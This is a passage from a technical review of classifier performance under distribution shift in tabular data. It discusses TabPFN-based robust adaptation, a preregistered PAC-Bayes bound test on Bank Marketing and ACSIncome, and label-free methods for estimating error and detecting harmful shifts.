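*Beyond IID* appears to contradict Cai and Ye. It found that validation by date or group worked slightly better on average than random validation and ranked the models the same way. The results probably differ because *Beyond IID* divided the training period into several intervals, held back each one in turn, and averaged the resulting models. Most of those models had therefore trained on the newest records, which largely removes the gap that Cai and Ye found harmful.

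### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. The user supplies labelled records as examples, and the model predicts the outcomes of new records without further training. TabPFN is the best-known family of these models.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, found no sign that the nine tabular foundation models they tested were especially robust to distribution shift. They used three TableShift tasks (loan repayment, voting and lead levels in children's blood) and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 from source to target, and models that did better on the source generally also did better on the target.

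They also compared models trained on real tables with models trained on artificial ones. That comparison is unreliable because they counted the TabPFN models as trained on real data, while other researchers describe TabPFN's training data as artificial.

The broader results in *Beyond IID* suggest that the type of split matters. Foundation models were competitive with tuned conventional models up to 100,000 training rows, even when the test data came from a later period. They did worse on larger datasets and when the test contained only new groups, such as a hospital or country absent from the training data. A split by state also tests models on new groups. Some of the researchers also develop TabPFN, so the foundation models' weaker results go against their own interest. However, the way they prepared grouped data put one version of TabPFN at a disadvantage, so the true gap may be smaller.

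*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) adapts the approach to data that changes over time. Cai and Ye left such methods out of their comparison because the methods tend to need a lot of computing power and depend on a particular type of model.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, October 2026) combines the foundation model TabPFN with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). To classify a new record, TabPFN gives each labelled example a weight, and the predicted chance of an outcome is the total weight of the examples with that outcome. Kim and colleagues retrained only the part of the network that adjusts these weights, about 0.016% of its parameters. In a simulation with two common and two rare groups, retraining raised the share of weight given to examples from the same group from 23% to 56% for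 a typical record from a rare group.

Training did not require knowing the real groups. The cluster version sorted the training records into clusters within each outcome class and trained against the worst mix of clusters. The subset version made predictions from different subsets of the training data and trained against unfavourable mixtures of those predictions, with small changes to the inputs.

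They tested both versions on ACSIncome, training in one state and testing in another, with no data from the test state used for training or validation. They divided people by sex and income into four groups, such as women with high incomes, and recorded the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. They did the same for race and averaged the two figures. The table gives this average in per cent.

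| Source and target | XGBoost | TabPFN | Cluster version | Subset version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 62.0 | 61.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 72.0 | 71.9 | 66.4 | 70.5 |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.0 | 59.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| Average | 64.3 | 64.2 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

TabPFN without DRO did no better than XGBoost. Adding DRO raised TabPFN's average over the three transfers by 4.2 points in the cluster version and 7.7 in the subset version, but both versions did worse than plain TabPFN on the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan. If the three transfers are treated as a sample of possible transfers, the average gains have standard errors of about 4.8 and 4.5 points. The cluster version also raised the averages of four other foundation models by 2.2 to 7.2 points.

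Much of the gain has little to do with testing in a different state. When Kim and colleagues trained and tested within the same state, the subset version still gained 4.4 points and the cluster version 4.3, as much as the cluster version gained between states.

Plain TabPFN had a worst-group accuracy of 71.9% in Michigan when trained on data from Massachusetts, but only 63.5% when trained on data from Michigan. This may be because pay is higher in Massachusetts, so a model trained there probably predicts incomes above $50,000 more often and misses fewer of Michigan's high earners. Robust training may also make a model predict high incomes more often, which would help a model that predicts too few but could harm one that already predicts enough.

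A lower cut-off for predicting a high income could therefore produce part of the same gain. Kim and colleagues' baselines included a version of TabPFN that gives both outcomes equal weight. They report a higher average worst-group accuracy for their method than for the baselines that did not use group labels, so a change in the balance of predictions is probably not the whole explanation.

The largest gain in the study was on Bank Marketing, where the cluster version raised worst-group accuracy from 43.0% to 80.1%, but this is probably not evidence of how it handles change over time. Kim and colleagues used 32,551 contacts for training, 8,138 for validation and 4,522 for the test, following the data preparation in Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data*. The test set is one tenth of the file, rounded up, and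 the study's credit card and online shopping test sets are exactly one tenth, which suggests that all three datasets were split at random by the same rule rather than by date. A test set of the last 4,522 contacts by date would have included every call after October 2009, when the bank was calling far fewer clients.

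## A preregistered test of error bounds on both datasets

A developer with no target labels might still want a guaranteed upper limit on the classifier's target risk. Enabe (2026) tested such a limit on both Bank Marketing and ACSIncome in *Anytime and Difficulty-Adaptive PAC-Bayes*. Enabe preregistered the test, fixing the splits, random seeds and success thresholds before looking at the results.

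The limit is valid only under covariate shift. It failed on three of the six splits, and Enabe concluded that these were the splits that violated this assumption. The limit can also fail for other reasons, so testing this conclusion requires some detail about how the method works.

### Learning the weights

A neural network estimates the importance weight r(x) of each source record from its inputs. The true weight r* is unknown in real data, but the network can still learn to approach it. The average squared distance between the two expands to

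E_Q[(r − r*)²] = E_Q[r²] − 2E_P[r] + E_Q[r*²].

The middle term follows from the weighting identity, which turns the source average of r* × r into a target average of r. The last term does not depend on the network, so training can minimise the first two, which require only the inputs from both datasets.

Enabe added two constraints that the true weights satisfy. The weights must average 1 over the source, and the weighted source averages of three inputs must equal the target averages. These were age, account balance and call duration for the bank, and age, education and weekly working hours for the census. The training algorithm increases the penalty on a constraint for as long as the network violates it.

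The average weight came within 0.014 of 1 on the bank split and within 0.017 from California to South Dakota. On the bank split, the second constraint reduced the remaining mismatch in average age by 92% and in average duration by 55%. However, very different sets of weights can produce the same three averages, as Enabe showed with two artificial normal distributions whose true weights are known. Even without constraints, the network matched the averages of the input and its square to within sampling error, yet its typical distance from the true weights was 0.127, above the preregistered limit of 0.05. The constraints reduced the distance to 0.080, still above the limit.

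Because call duration is among the matched inputs, a bank could not calculate these weights before making its calls.

### A bound on the weighted error

The limit is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution of classifiers. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, for example, training produces a probability distribution over a network's parameters. The analyst first chooses a distribution π, the prior, without using the records from which the bound is calculated. After seeing those records, the analyst may choose a different distribution ρ, the posterior. The further ρ is from π, the larger the bound's safety margin, because a classifier fitted closely to the sample may have a low error there by chance.

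In its simplest form, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

weighted error ≤ measured weighted error + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln t + 2) / (2t − 1)].

The weighted error on the left is the average over the whole source population, and the measured error is the average over t source records. KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ρ is from π. Enabe set δ to 0.05, for a 95% guarantee, and randomised only the network's last layer.

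The formula requires every weighted loss to lie between 0 and 1, but importance weights can be much larger than 1. Enabe therefore clipped the weights, replacing any weight above 5 with 5, and divided the weighted losses by 5. Multiplying the resulting bound by 5 restores the original scale.

The real-data test used a tighter version based on the divergence between two error rates:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

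Let q be the measured weighted error divided by 5. The bound is 5 times the largest p for which kl(q‖p) is at most ε. In the usual version, ε is [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√t/δ)]/t, where t is the number of records. If the measured weighted error is 20%, KL(ρ‖π) is 5 and t is 32,000, then q is 0.04, ε is about 0.00043 and the largest p is about 0.046, so the bound is 23.0%. The simpler formula gives 28.9%.

*Practicality of Generalization Guarantees for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Neural Networks* evaluated existing bounds for shifted data on image classification and found all of them vacuous, meaning too high to be useful even if valid. Combining them with newer PAC-Bayes techniques tightened them greatly, and importance weighting worked well where overlap could be assumed.

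Enabe counted a bound as informative if it was below 50%, and the median bound over the six splits was 29.8%. For income, 50% is a lenient threshold. In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) counted the high earners in each state in the 2019 survey, using the same $50,000 cutoff. By their figures, always predicting "no" would be wrong for 32% of people in South Dakota and 36% in Vermont.

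### Fixed-time and anytime bounds

A fixed-time bound is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. If a developer recalculates it as records arrive and stops when it looks low enough, the bound has many chances to be wrong. An anytime bound holds at every sample size at once, so the developer can stop at any time.

To construct one, Enabe divided the sample sizes into epochs that double in length (100 to 199, 200 to 399, and so on). The first epoch gets half of the 5% chance of error, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, so the total never exceeds 5%. The proof also divides each epoch's share among its sample sizes. The description of the experiments omits this step. The omission is harmless here because the tested sizes double from 1,000 to 32,000, which puts each in a different epoch.

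The table continues the example above, with a measured weighted error of 20% at every size. The anytime column uses the chance of error allotted to each epoch.

| Source records | Fixed-time bound | Anytime bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.1% | 41.6% |
| 8,000 | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| 32,000 | 23.0% | 23.7% |

The safety margin allows only for sampling error, so it shrinks as the number of records grows. If Y|X had changed and the true target error were 25%, both bounds would contain it with 8,000 records but miss it with 32,000.

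### The six splits

For Bank Marketing, the source data covered months 1 to 18 (May 2008 to October 2009) and had 42,093 contacts, 8.7% of which ended in a sale. The target data began in month 25 (May 2010) and had 1,607 contacts, 50.6% of which ended in a sale. Enabe left out the six months in between to make the gap more realistic.

According to Enabe, the target runs to month 33, which would be January 2011, but the data documented by Cortez and Moro end in November 2010, month 31. If 33 was a generous upper limit, the error has no effect. If it came from a mistake in rebuilding the years, the other boundaries could be wrong too. Counting the contacts from May 2010 onwards in the original file would show which is the case.

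The full file has 45,211 contacts and 5,289 sales. Subtracting the source and target figures leaves 1,511 contacts and about 810 sales in the omitted months, a rate of about 54%. The sales rate had therefore already risen by the winter of 2009–10, when the bank cut its calls from about 2,300 a month to about 250. This timing fits a change in whom the bank called, but doesn't show whether the recorded inputs capture that change.

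The other five splits use the 2018 ACSIncome data: California to South Dakota, New York to Vermont, Texas to Wyoming, Florida to Alaska, and California to New York. Enabe gives target sizes of 4,900 to 42,500 records, but in the 2019 data Ghodsi and colleagues counted only 3,770 usable records for Vermont, 3,417 for Alaska and 3,154 for Wyoming. Enabe's minimum is close to South Dakota's 4,949, so it may apply only to that state. Smaller targets would make the measured target errors noisier.

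### Gains from weighting

The learned weights supply the bound and can also be used to train a classifier. Enabe compared classifiers trained with and without the weights, using ten random seeds per split. The gains below are median relative reductions in target error. If a classifier's error is 25%, a gain of 5.92% lowers it by about 1.5 percentage points.

| Source and target | Gain from weighting |
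|---|---|
| California to South Dakota | 5.92% |
| Texas to Wyoming | 2.77% |
| New York to Vermont | 2.62% |
| California to New York | 1.42% |
| Florida to Alaska | −1.88% to −5.91% |

Four pairs exceeded the preregistered 1% threshold, and success required two. However, a pair counted if any of the three versions of the network (without constraints, with the first constraint, or with both) exceeded 1%. Choosing the best of three after the test makes the gains look somewhat larger than a developer should expect. For the Florida-to-Alaska pair, all three versions made the classifier worse.

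The largest gain came on the split where Liu and colleagues attributed 65% of the loss to changed outcomes. The two findings are compatible because weighting can still reduce the part of the loss that comes from the inputs.

Enabe also compared the network with three older ways to estimate weights. The preregistered standard was a target error no more than 2% above the older method's. The best version of the network for each split met this standard on five of six splits against KLIEP and uLSIF, which build the weights from simple bump-shaped functions. However, both methods weighted the records almost equally, with an effective sample size of about 97% of the records, so the comparison was close to one with no weighting.

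If the shift in the bank split is a covariate shift, such weights cannot be right. Weights that average 1 and have an effective sample size of 97% have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so they could raise the share of sales from 8.7% to at most 13.7%. The target's share is 50.6%, and the true weights would have an effective sample size of at most 31%. Enabe ran KLIEP and uLSIF with default settings and acknowledged that tuning might have improved them.

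The third method converts the output of a domain classifier into weights and was a stronger competitor. Its effective sample size ranged from 9% to 28%. The network beat it on five splits and lost by about 1.7% on the split from California to New York.

### How often the bounds held

Coverage here is the share of the ten seeds for which the bound was at least as high as the error on held-out target records. For the anytime bound, Enabe instead calculated this share over all combinations of seed and sample size.

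| Source and target | Fixed-time coverage | Anytime coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| California to South Dakota | 0.30 | 0.767 |
| Florida to Alaska | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| New York to Vermont | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Texas to Wyoming | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| California to New York | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The preregistered test required the fixed-time bound to have a median coverage of at least 0.90. The median was 0.70, halfway between 0.40 and 1.00, so the bound failed the test. Enabe reported this failure without loosening the threshold.

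The anytime bound passed with a median score of 1.00 across six splits. Four perfect scores guarantee that median, regardless of the other two. On the bank split, the bound held in only 1 of 40 combinations.

Counting combinations of run and size also overstates how well the anytime bound did, because its guarantee covers every size in a run at once. On the bank split, it failed at one or more of the four sizes in every run. From California to South Dakota, it failed in 14 of 60 combinations. Each run has six sizes, so those failures must come from at least three of the ten runs, and the bound held at every size in at most 70% of runs. In the earlier artificial test, Enabe counted whole runs, and the anytime bound held in all 100.

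The anytime bound is higher than the fixed-time bound, especially at small sample sizes, as Enabe points out. This accounts for the improvement from 0.40 to 1.00 for Florida to Alaska, where the fixed-time bound may have missed by only a small amount. The improvement does not mean that the anytime bound works better when an assumption is broken.

According to Enabe's summary of the real-data test, eight of nine preregistered claims succeeded. The paper's list shows seven successes, because one claim failed and another, about methods for controlling large weights, was never tested.

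### Base rates as an explanation

Enabe observed that fixed-time coverage fell as the change in the base rate grew. Coverage was 1.00 on the three splits that Enabe calls "label-invariant", and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.00 where the base rate changed by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points. Enabe inferred that "label shift", used here for any change in the base rate, had violated the covariate shift assumption, so the bound no longer held.

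The inference is too strong, because the base rate can change under pure covariate shift, as it did in Target 1 of the invented example at the start of the report. The base rate can also stay the same when Y|X changes, if rises in some groups cancel falls in others.

The pattern itself rests on little evidence. Coverage values of 0.30 and 0.40 differ by one run in ten. If coverage were unrelated to base rates, the three failures would still fall on the three largest base-rate changes one time in 20. The 2019 figures from Ghodsi and colleagues also cast doubt on the order of the splits.

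| Source and target | Source base rate, 2019 | Target base rate, 2019 | Change in points | Fixed-time coverage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to South Dakota | 43.9% | 31.5% | 12.3 | 0.30 |
| New York to Vermont | 44.4% | 36.0% | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Florida to Alaska | 35.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 | 0.40 |
| Texas to Wyoming | 39.2% | 37.2% | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| California to New York | 43.9% | 44.4% | 0.6 | 1.00 |

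The shift from New York to Vermont was not label-invariant in 2019. Its gap of 8.5 points is about ten times the standard error due to Vermont's small sample, and is unlikely to have been near zero a year earlier. The gap was also larger than the one from Florida to Alaska, although the bound held in every run for Vermont and failed in most runs for Alaska. Sampling error could explain the difference between the two gaps, but a gap this large in Vermont would still break the one-to-one pattern.

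High coverage doesn't show that the shift is covariate shift either, because the bound is an upper limit on error. If Y|X changes in a way that makes the classifier more accurate, the bound will hold even though its assumption is false.

The target risk can exceed the clipped weighted error for three reasons:

target risk − clipped weighted error = {R_P(h) − E_Q[r* · loss]} + E_Q[(r* − r) · loss] + E_Q[(r − min(r, 5)) · loss].

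Here r* is the true weight for the inputs alone. The term in braces is the effect of changed outcomes, which is zero under covariate shift. The second term is the effect of errors in the learned weights, and the third is the effect of clipping. The PAC-Bayes margin covers none of the three. Enabe recognises that the weights must be accurate for the bound to apply to the target, but attributes the failures to changed outcomes.

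That explanation is probably partly right for California to South Dakota, given the 65% share that Liu and colleagues found by comparing outcomes directly. For Florida to Alaska, poor weights are a serious alternative explanation, since weighting made the classifier itself worse. People whom Ghodsi and colleagues class as neither white nor Black made up 37.2% of the Alaskan records and 8.2% of the Floridian ones, so their true weights must average about 4.5. Alaska Natives are rare in Florida, so they probably need weights much larger than the limit of 5.

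An artificial covariate shift would help distinguish these explanations. Selecting Californians by age, as Liu and colleagues did, changes the share of high earners but not Y|X. If the bound failed on such a split, a change in Y|X could not be the reason. Enabe's artificial test cannot be used for this because its data have no outcome separate from the input.

### Clipping at 5

On the bank split, clipping alone could have made the estimate too low. Consider a rule that always predicts "no". It is wrong for every sale, so its error is 8.7% in the source and 50.6% in the target. No source record can have a weight above 5, so the rule's clipped weighted error cannot exceed

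5 × 8.7% = 43.5%.

This is at least 7.1 points below the true target error, even if Y|X has not changed and the network has learned the weights perfectly. Under covariate shift, the true weights of the source contacts that ended in a sale would have to average 50.6/8.7, or about 5.8, so a limit of 5 necessarily lowers some of these weights.

The calculation does not prove that clipping caused the bank failure, because the safety margin is added to the 43.5% and could have exceeded 7.1 points. Enabe's classifier also may not have predicted "no" for everyone. But any classifier's clipped weighted error cannot be more than five times its source error, so one with a source error of 8% could never have an estimate above 40%, whatever the target was like.

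Clipping is a standard way to stop a few records from dominating an estimate. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) analysed it for a form of regression. Lowering the limit makes the estimate more stable but also more biased, and the predictions approach the correct function only if the limit rises at a suitable rate as the sample grows. With the limit fixed at 5, more source data reduces the safety margin but does not remove the bias.

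The bias depends on how much of the target the clipped weights leave out. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) measures this as the average difference between the true and clipped weights. If students make up 1% of the source and 20% of the target, their true weight is 20. Clipping it to 5 makes them count as 5% of the target instead of 20%. The estimated error can then be up to 15 percentage points too low, depending on how many students the classifier misclassifies.

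Some guarantees avoid this bias by assuming that no true weight exceeds a set limit. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) makes this assumption for classifiers that output a set of possible answers. A limit of 5 would be valid only if no kind of record were more than five times as common in the target as in the source. On the bank split, the average weight for sales under covariate shift is 5.8, so some weights must exceed 5.

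Enabe used higher limits of 20 and 60 in the artificial tests with large shifts. Repeating the bank test with similar limits would show how much of the failure came from clipping, although the safety margin would grow with the limit. If the bound still failed with a limit of 20 and accurate weights, changed outcomes would be the more likely cause.

The later study *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) encountered the same problem of narrow margins on census income data when it estimated quantities for one state using data from another. The state samples were so large that sampling error was small, and intervals that accounted for little beyond this error contained the true value too rarely. The study's own intervals also account for random differences between the states' distributions. Their coverage was much better but still too low for several target states, including California,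 New York and Tennessee.

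## Estimating error and detecting harmful shifts without labels

Many organisations want only a good estimate of a classifier's current error, or a warning when it rises, rather than the guaranteed upper limit that Enabe tested. Both are difficult because outcomes arrive later than inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and that fraud may be discovered only after an investigation. Meanwhile, engineers watch for changes in the inputs, although these changes are only weakly related to losses in performance.

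### Estimating the current error

One way to estimate the current error is to apply importance weights to the source errors. In the invented example from the start of the report, this estimates the error at 42% for Target 1, which is correct, and 18% for Target 2, where the true error is also 42%.

Another way is to average the classifier's own confidence. Let η(x) be its estimated chance of a positive outcome for inputs x. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chose, and the estimated error is

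1 − average over the target of max(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

Raw scores are often too confident, so the developer first recalibrates them on labelled source records so that, for example, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% are positive. In the invented example, a calibrated model has 90% confidence in group A and 50% in group B. Its average confidence is 58% on Target 1 and 82% on Target 2, so the estimated errors are again 42% and 18%.

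Averaging confidence avoids the large weights that reduce the effective sample size, but it can fail even under covariate shift. Suppose two kinds of people both get a score of 70%, but the true chance of a positive outcome is 60% for one kind and 80% for the other. If the source has equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated there. If the first kind makes up four fifths of these people in the target, only 64% are positive, so the true error is 36% while the estimate is still 30%. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proved for a simplified kind of shift that the fall in average confidence matches the fall in accuracy, up to calibration errors, including those on the target, which nobody can check without outcomes.

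Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, match selected averages of the target instead of estimating the full importance weight. Many sets of weights can reproduce the same averages, and their method, EPA, uses the set closest to equal weighting, as measured by the KL divergence. The weight of source record i is

wᵢ = exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ξ · Φ(xⱼ)),

where Φ(x) lists the quantities to match and ξ holds one coefficient for each. The estimated target error is the weighted sum of the source losses.

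For tabular data, the method divides each input and the model's score into ten bins and matches the share of records in every bin. Matching each input separately does not ensure that combinations of inputs match. For example, two states could have the same shares of graduates and of full-time workers but different shares of full-time graduates. Matching the score helps here because a model will usually give full-time graduates high scores.

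### Results on ACSIncome

Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA on pairs of states and years from 2014 to 2018. They defined error as the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a prediction of 70% for a high earner counts as an error of 0.3. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimates for linear models and the true target error. The domain classifier's weights are ordinary importance weights. SEES-C is an earlier method that assumes that only a few inputs, and possibly the outcome, have shifted.

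| True change in error | EPA | Domain classifier | SEES-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8.2 to −4.1 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| −4.1 to −0.1 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| −0.1 to 16.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 16.0 to 31.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.7 |

EPA was the most accurate in every row. In the second row, assuming no change would give an error of at most 4.1 points. The domain classifier was far less accurate than that, and EPA may have been no better.

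Amoukou and colleagues also report that EPA detected 96% of the harmful shifts, meaning those that raised the error, and that the other methods detected none. The second result is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, because an estimate within 1.7 points of a rise of at least 16 points must also show a large rise. Unless that row contains very few pairs, the alarm must have required more than a higher estimate, so the detection rates are a less reliable comparison than the estimates.

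On pairs where XGBoost's error rose by 24 to 34 points, EPA's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.7 for the domain classifier and 18.6 for SEES-C. EPA detected 98% of all harmful shifts in this test, and the domain classifier detected 84%. The error rose by at least 4.2 points in every pair, so no method could have raised a false alarm. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy improved in some states, so these pairs are not typical of transfer between states. The rises of 24 to 34 points are also much larger than the losses of about 10 points that Liu and colleagues found when they moved models from California to Puerto Rico and South Dakota.

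The accuracy of EPA is surprising, since Liu and colleagues attributed most of the loss between states to changed outcomes, which weights based on inputs cannot correct. One possible reason is that inputs and outcomes often change together. For example, a state with fewer graduates may also pay graduates less. A simpler possible explanation for linear models is that a model too simple for the data makes different errors for different kinds of worker, so the mix of workers affects its average error more.

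The theory behind EPA gives little reassurance here. If the matched quantities can represent every disagreement between two classifiers of the chosen type, then

|target error − weighted source error| ≤ λ,

where λ is the lowest total error that any one classifier of that type can have on the weighted source and the target together. λ is near zero when the inputs almost determine the outcome. In ACSIncome, even a good classifier misclassifies about a fifth of people on each side, so λ is about 0.4, and the guarantee allows the estimate to be wrong by 40 points even without a shift.

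### Intervals that allow for random differences between states

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* treats part of the shift as unpredictable and widens its intervals to account for it. It estimates the share of people in a state who earn over $50,000 rather than a classifier's error, but the problem is similar because the analyst has inputs and outcomes from one state and only inputs from another.

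The model has two steps. The systematic step changes the mix of some recorded inputs, as in covariate shift. The random step then makes many small groups slightly more or less common, with no preferred direction. These groups are defined by both inputs and outcome, so the random step also changes Y|X.

In the simplest version, which has only the random step, the difference between the two states' sample averages of any quantity f has variance

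(1/n_source + 1/n_target + δ²) × Var(f),

where δ² measures the strength of the random step. Suppose that each state has 5,000 records and 37% of people are high earners. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±1.9 percentage points for the difference in that share. If δ² is 0.01, the interval is about ±9.7 points. More records would shrink the first interval towards zero but hardly change the second.

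The analyst cannot observe the target outcomes and so estimates δ² from the inputs. If input averages typically differ between the states by a tenth of a standard deviation, beyond what sampling error and systematic shift explain, δ² is about 0.01. The key assumption is that the outcome has shifted by a similar amount.

The study compared this approach with two methods that assume covariate shift and account only for sampling error. One combines importance weights with a model of the outcome, and the other uses the least variable weights that balance the average inputs. The new method had lower errors across the target states, especially in Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee, where the older methods did badly. A version without importance weights did nearly as well, so much of the older methods' error probably came from unstable weights.

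Coverage was also higher, but still too low in several states. The study presents the census data as a stress test in which any model of the shift may be wrong, and suggests that outcomes may have shifted more than inputs. The fixed $50,000 threshold could plausibly explain this, and would also make the errors systematic. Estimates for a state with high pay would tend to be too low whichever state the source data came from, whereas the random step assumes no preferred direction.

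### Alarms based on predicted errors

Detecting that a model's error has risen is easier than estimating the error. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's error on each record. Even poor predictions can be useful, provided they usually rank records with large errors above records with small ones.

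The developer uses labelled source data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, and flags every record above it. The cut-off must keep the share of mistaken flags below a set limit, such as 20%, while catching as many high-error records as possible. After deployment, the system tracks the share of records flagged and puts error margins around that share that remain valid however often someone checks it. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if mistaken flags do not become more common after deployment.

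The recommended version compares correct flags in the source with an estimate of correct flags since deployment. The terms for mistaken flags cancel out, so the alarm sounds when

flagged share since deployment − flagged share in the source > safety margins.

The alarm thus detects an increase in the kinds of record on which the model used to make large errors.

For the census test, they trained a random forest for each state on half of its 2014 records and used the other half for the error model. They applied each model to the 50 other states and territories in each of five years, for a total of 250 targets per model. Every test began with source data and switched to the target at record 3,300. The table compares the method with a simpler alarm that tracks the average predicted error.

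| Alarm | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms as a share of all alarms | Average delay in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged records | 48% | 1.9% | 427 |
| Average predicted error | 1% | 19% | 1,645 |

The alarm based on flagged records was nearly always right when it sounded, but it missed about half of the harmful shifts. Some of the misses may not matter, because Amoukou and colleagues counted even the smallest rise in error as harmful.

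The delay depends on the experimental setup, because the alarm uses the average since deployment. After 427 target records, the target still makes up only 11% of the total, so if the flagged share doubled from 20% to 40%, the running average would be only about 22%. A system that had run longer before the shift would react more slowly. At the bank's calling rate in the last year of its private data, 427 contacts would take about four months.

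### Alarms based on feature attributions

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compare how a model uses its inputs before and after deployment. They use Shapley values to calculate how much each input raised or lowered the prediction for each record. They then train a linear classifier to tell the values for the source data from those for new data. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its inputs in the same way as before.

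These attributions can reveal changes that separate checks of each input miss. In an artificial example, two inputs kept their individual distributions but became correlated, with a coefficient of 0.2, and the outcome depended on their product. With 50,000 records from each side of the shift, standard tests on the individual inputs detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Testing attributions can also avoid flagging a change in an input that the model does not use.

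But a change in attributions need not be harmful. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, the outcome is the sum of two inputs plus noise, and the model has learned exactly that rule. When the two inputs swap ranges, the attributions change but the model stays just as accurate. Mougan and colleagues therefore describe their method as a source of hints for engineers, and acknowledge that it does not get around the proofs that nobody can predict a loss of performance from inputs alone.

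### An alarm for tabular foundation models

CALD, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, is for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. It briefly retrains the network's last layers to classify a small labelled set of source records correctly while contradicting the network's original predictions on a batch of new records. The loss on the labelled records stays high if the new records resemble the source, because the two objectives conflict, but it falls if the new records are very different, because the network can then do both.

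They repeat the procedure on 50 batches of source records to decide how low a loss is unusual. The alarm sounds if the loss for the new batch is below the 5th percentile of those results. If the settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. Their main results do not have this guarantee, because they chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted.

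Across 14 datasets, a shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On six of the seven harmful shifts, at least one of the two networks raised an alarm in 99% or more of tests. The Bank Marketing and ACSIncome shifts counted as benign, so the correct result for both was no alarm.

| Dataset | Fall in accuracy | Silent with TabPFN | Silent with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 4.4 points | 2% | 0% |
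| ACSIncome | 3.1 points | 98% | 42% |

The alarms on Bank Marketing may not be mistakes. The 4.8-point limit comes from a cautious formula for sampling error with 1,280 records, not from a judgement about how large a loss matters. With 1,280 independent records on each side, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is at most 2 points, so a fall of 4.4 points is probably real, and a bank might well want to know about it.

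The 15 other methods in the comparison also raised alarms on Bank Marketing, each in at least 58% of tests. The inputs therefore differed a great deal between the two parts of the data. This is consistent with a large covariate shift but does not rule out a Y|X shift as well.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why an alarm can be sensitive to the inputs and still be a poor guide to harm. If r is the ratio of the target distribution to the source distribution, for inputs and outcomes together, then

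fall in accuracy = average over the source of [(r − 1) · loss].

The loss is zero for every correctly classified record, so accuracy changes only when the frequency of misclassified records changes. An alarm based on inputs also goes off when one group of correctly classified people replaces another. Nguyen and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a combined alarm that also requires average confidence to fall. This can remove false alarms but cannot detect anything that CALD alone would miss.

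### Faults in the recorded data

Inputs can also appear to shift because of a fault in the software that records them. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one simulation, less active users became more common. In another, a failed database join set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, although they were as active as before.

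The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score. Optimal transport here pairs new records with similar labelled ones, assuming that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did not.

| Simulated change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

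Importance weighting worked well when the users had changed. After the failed join, it gave too much weight to truly inactive source users, who are more likely to cancel than the active users whose records now contained zeros. The failed join had created a Y|X shift in the recorded data, although the actual relationship between activity and cancelling had not changed. When the users had changed and the join had also failed, assuming no change was better than either method.

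Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both system faults and changes in the user population on labelled reference data. If the system's logs show that a join failed for half of the users, the engineer makes the same join fail for half of the reference records, reweights those records to match the current users, and measures the model's performance. The engineer then repeats the test without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating faults from population changes generally improved both estimates. The approach requires logs that show the fault.

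The household relationship codes changed in the 2019 census files, which creates a similar hazard. If an analyst applied a 2018 model to later files without translating the codes, the result would look like a population shift, but the remedy would be to translate the codes rather than retrain the model.

### Outcome changes that leave the inputs untouched

All these alarms are computed from the new inputs, using a fixed model and fixed source data. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of the result also stays the same, however the outcomes change.

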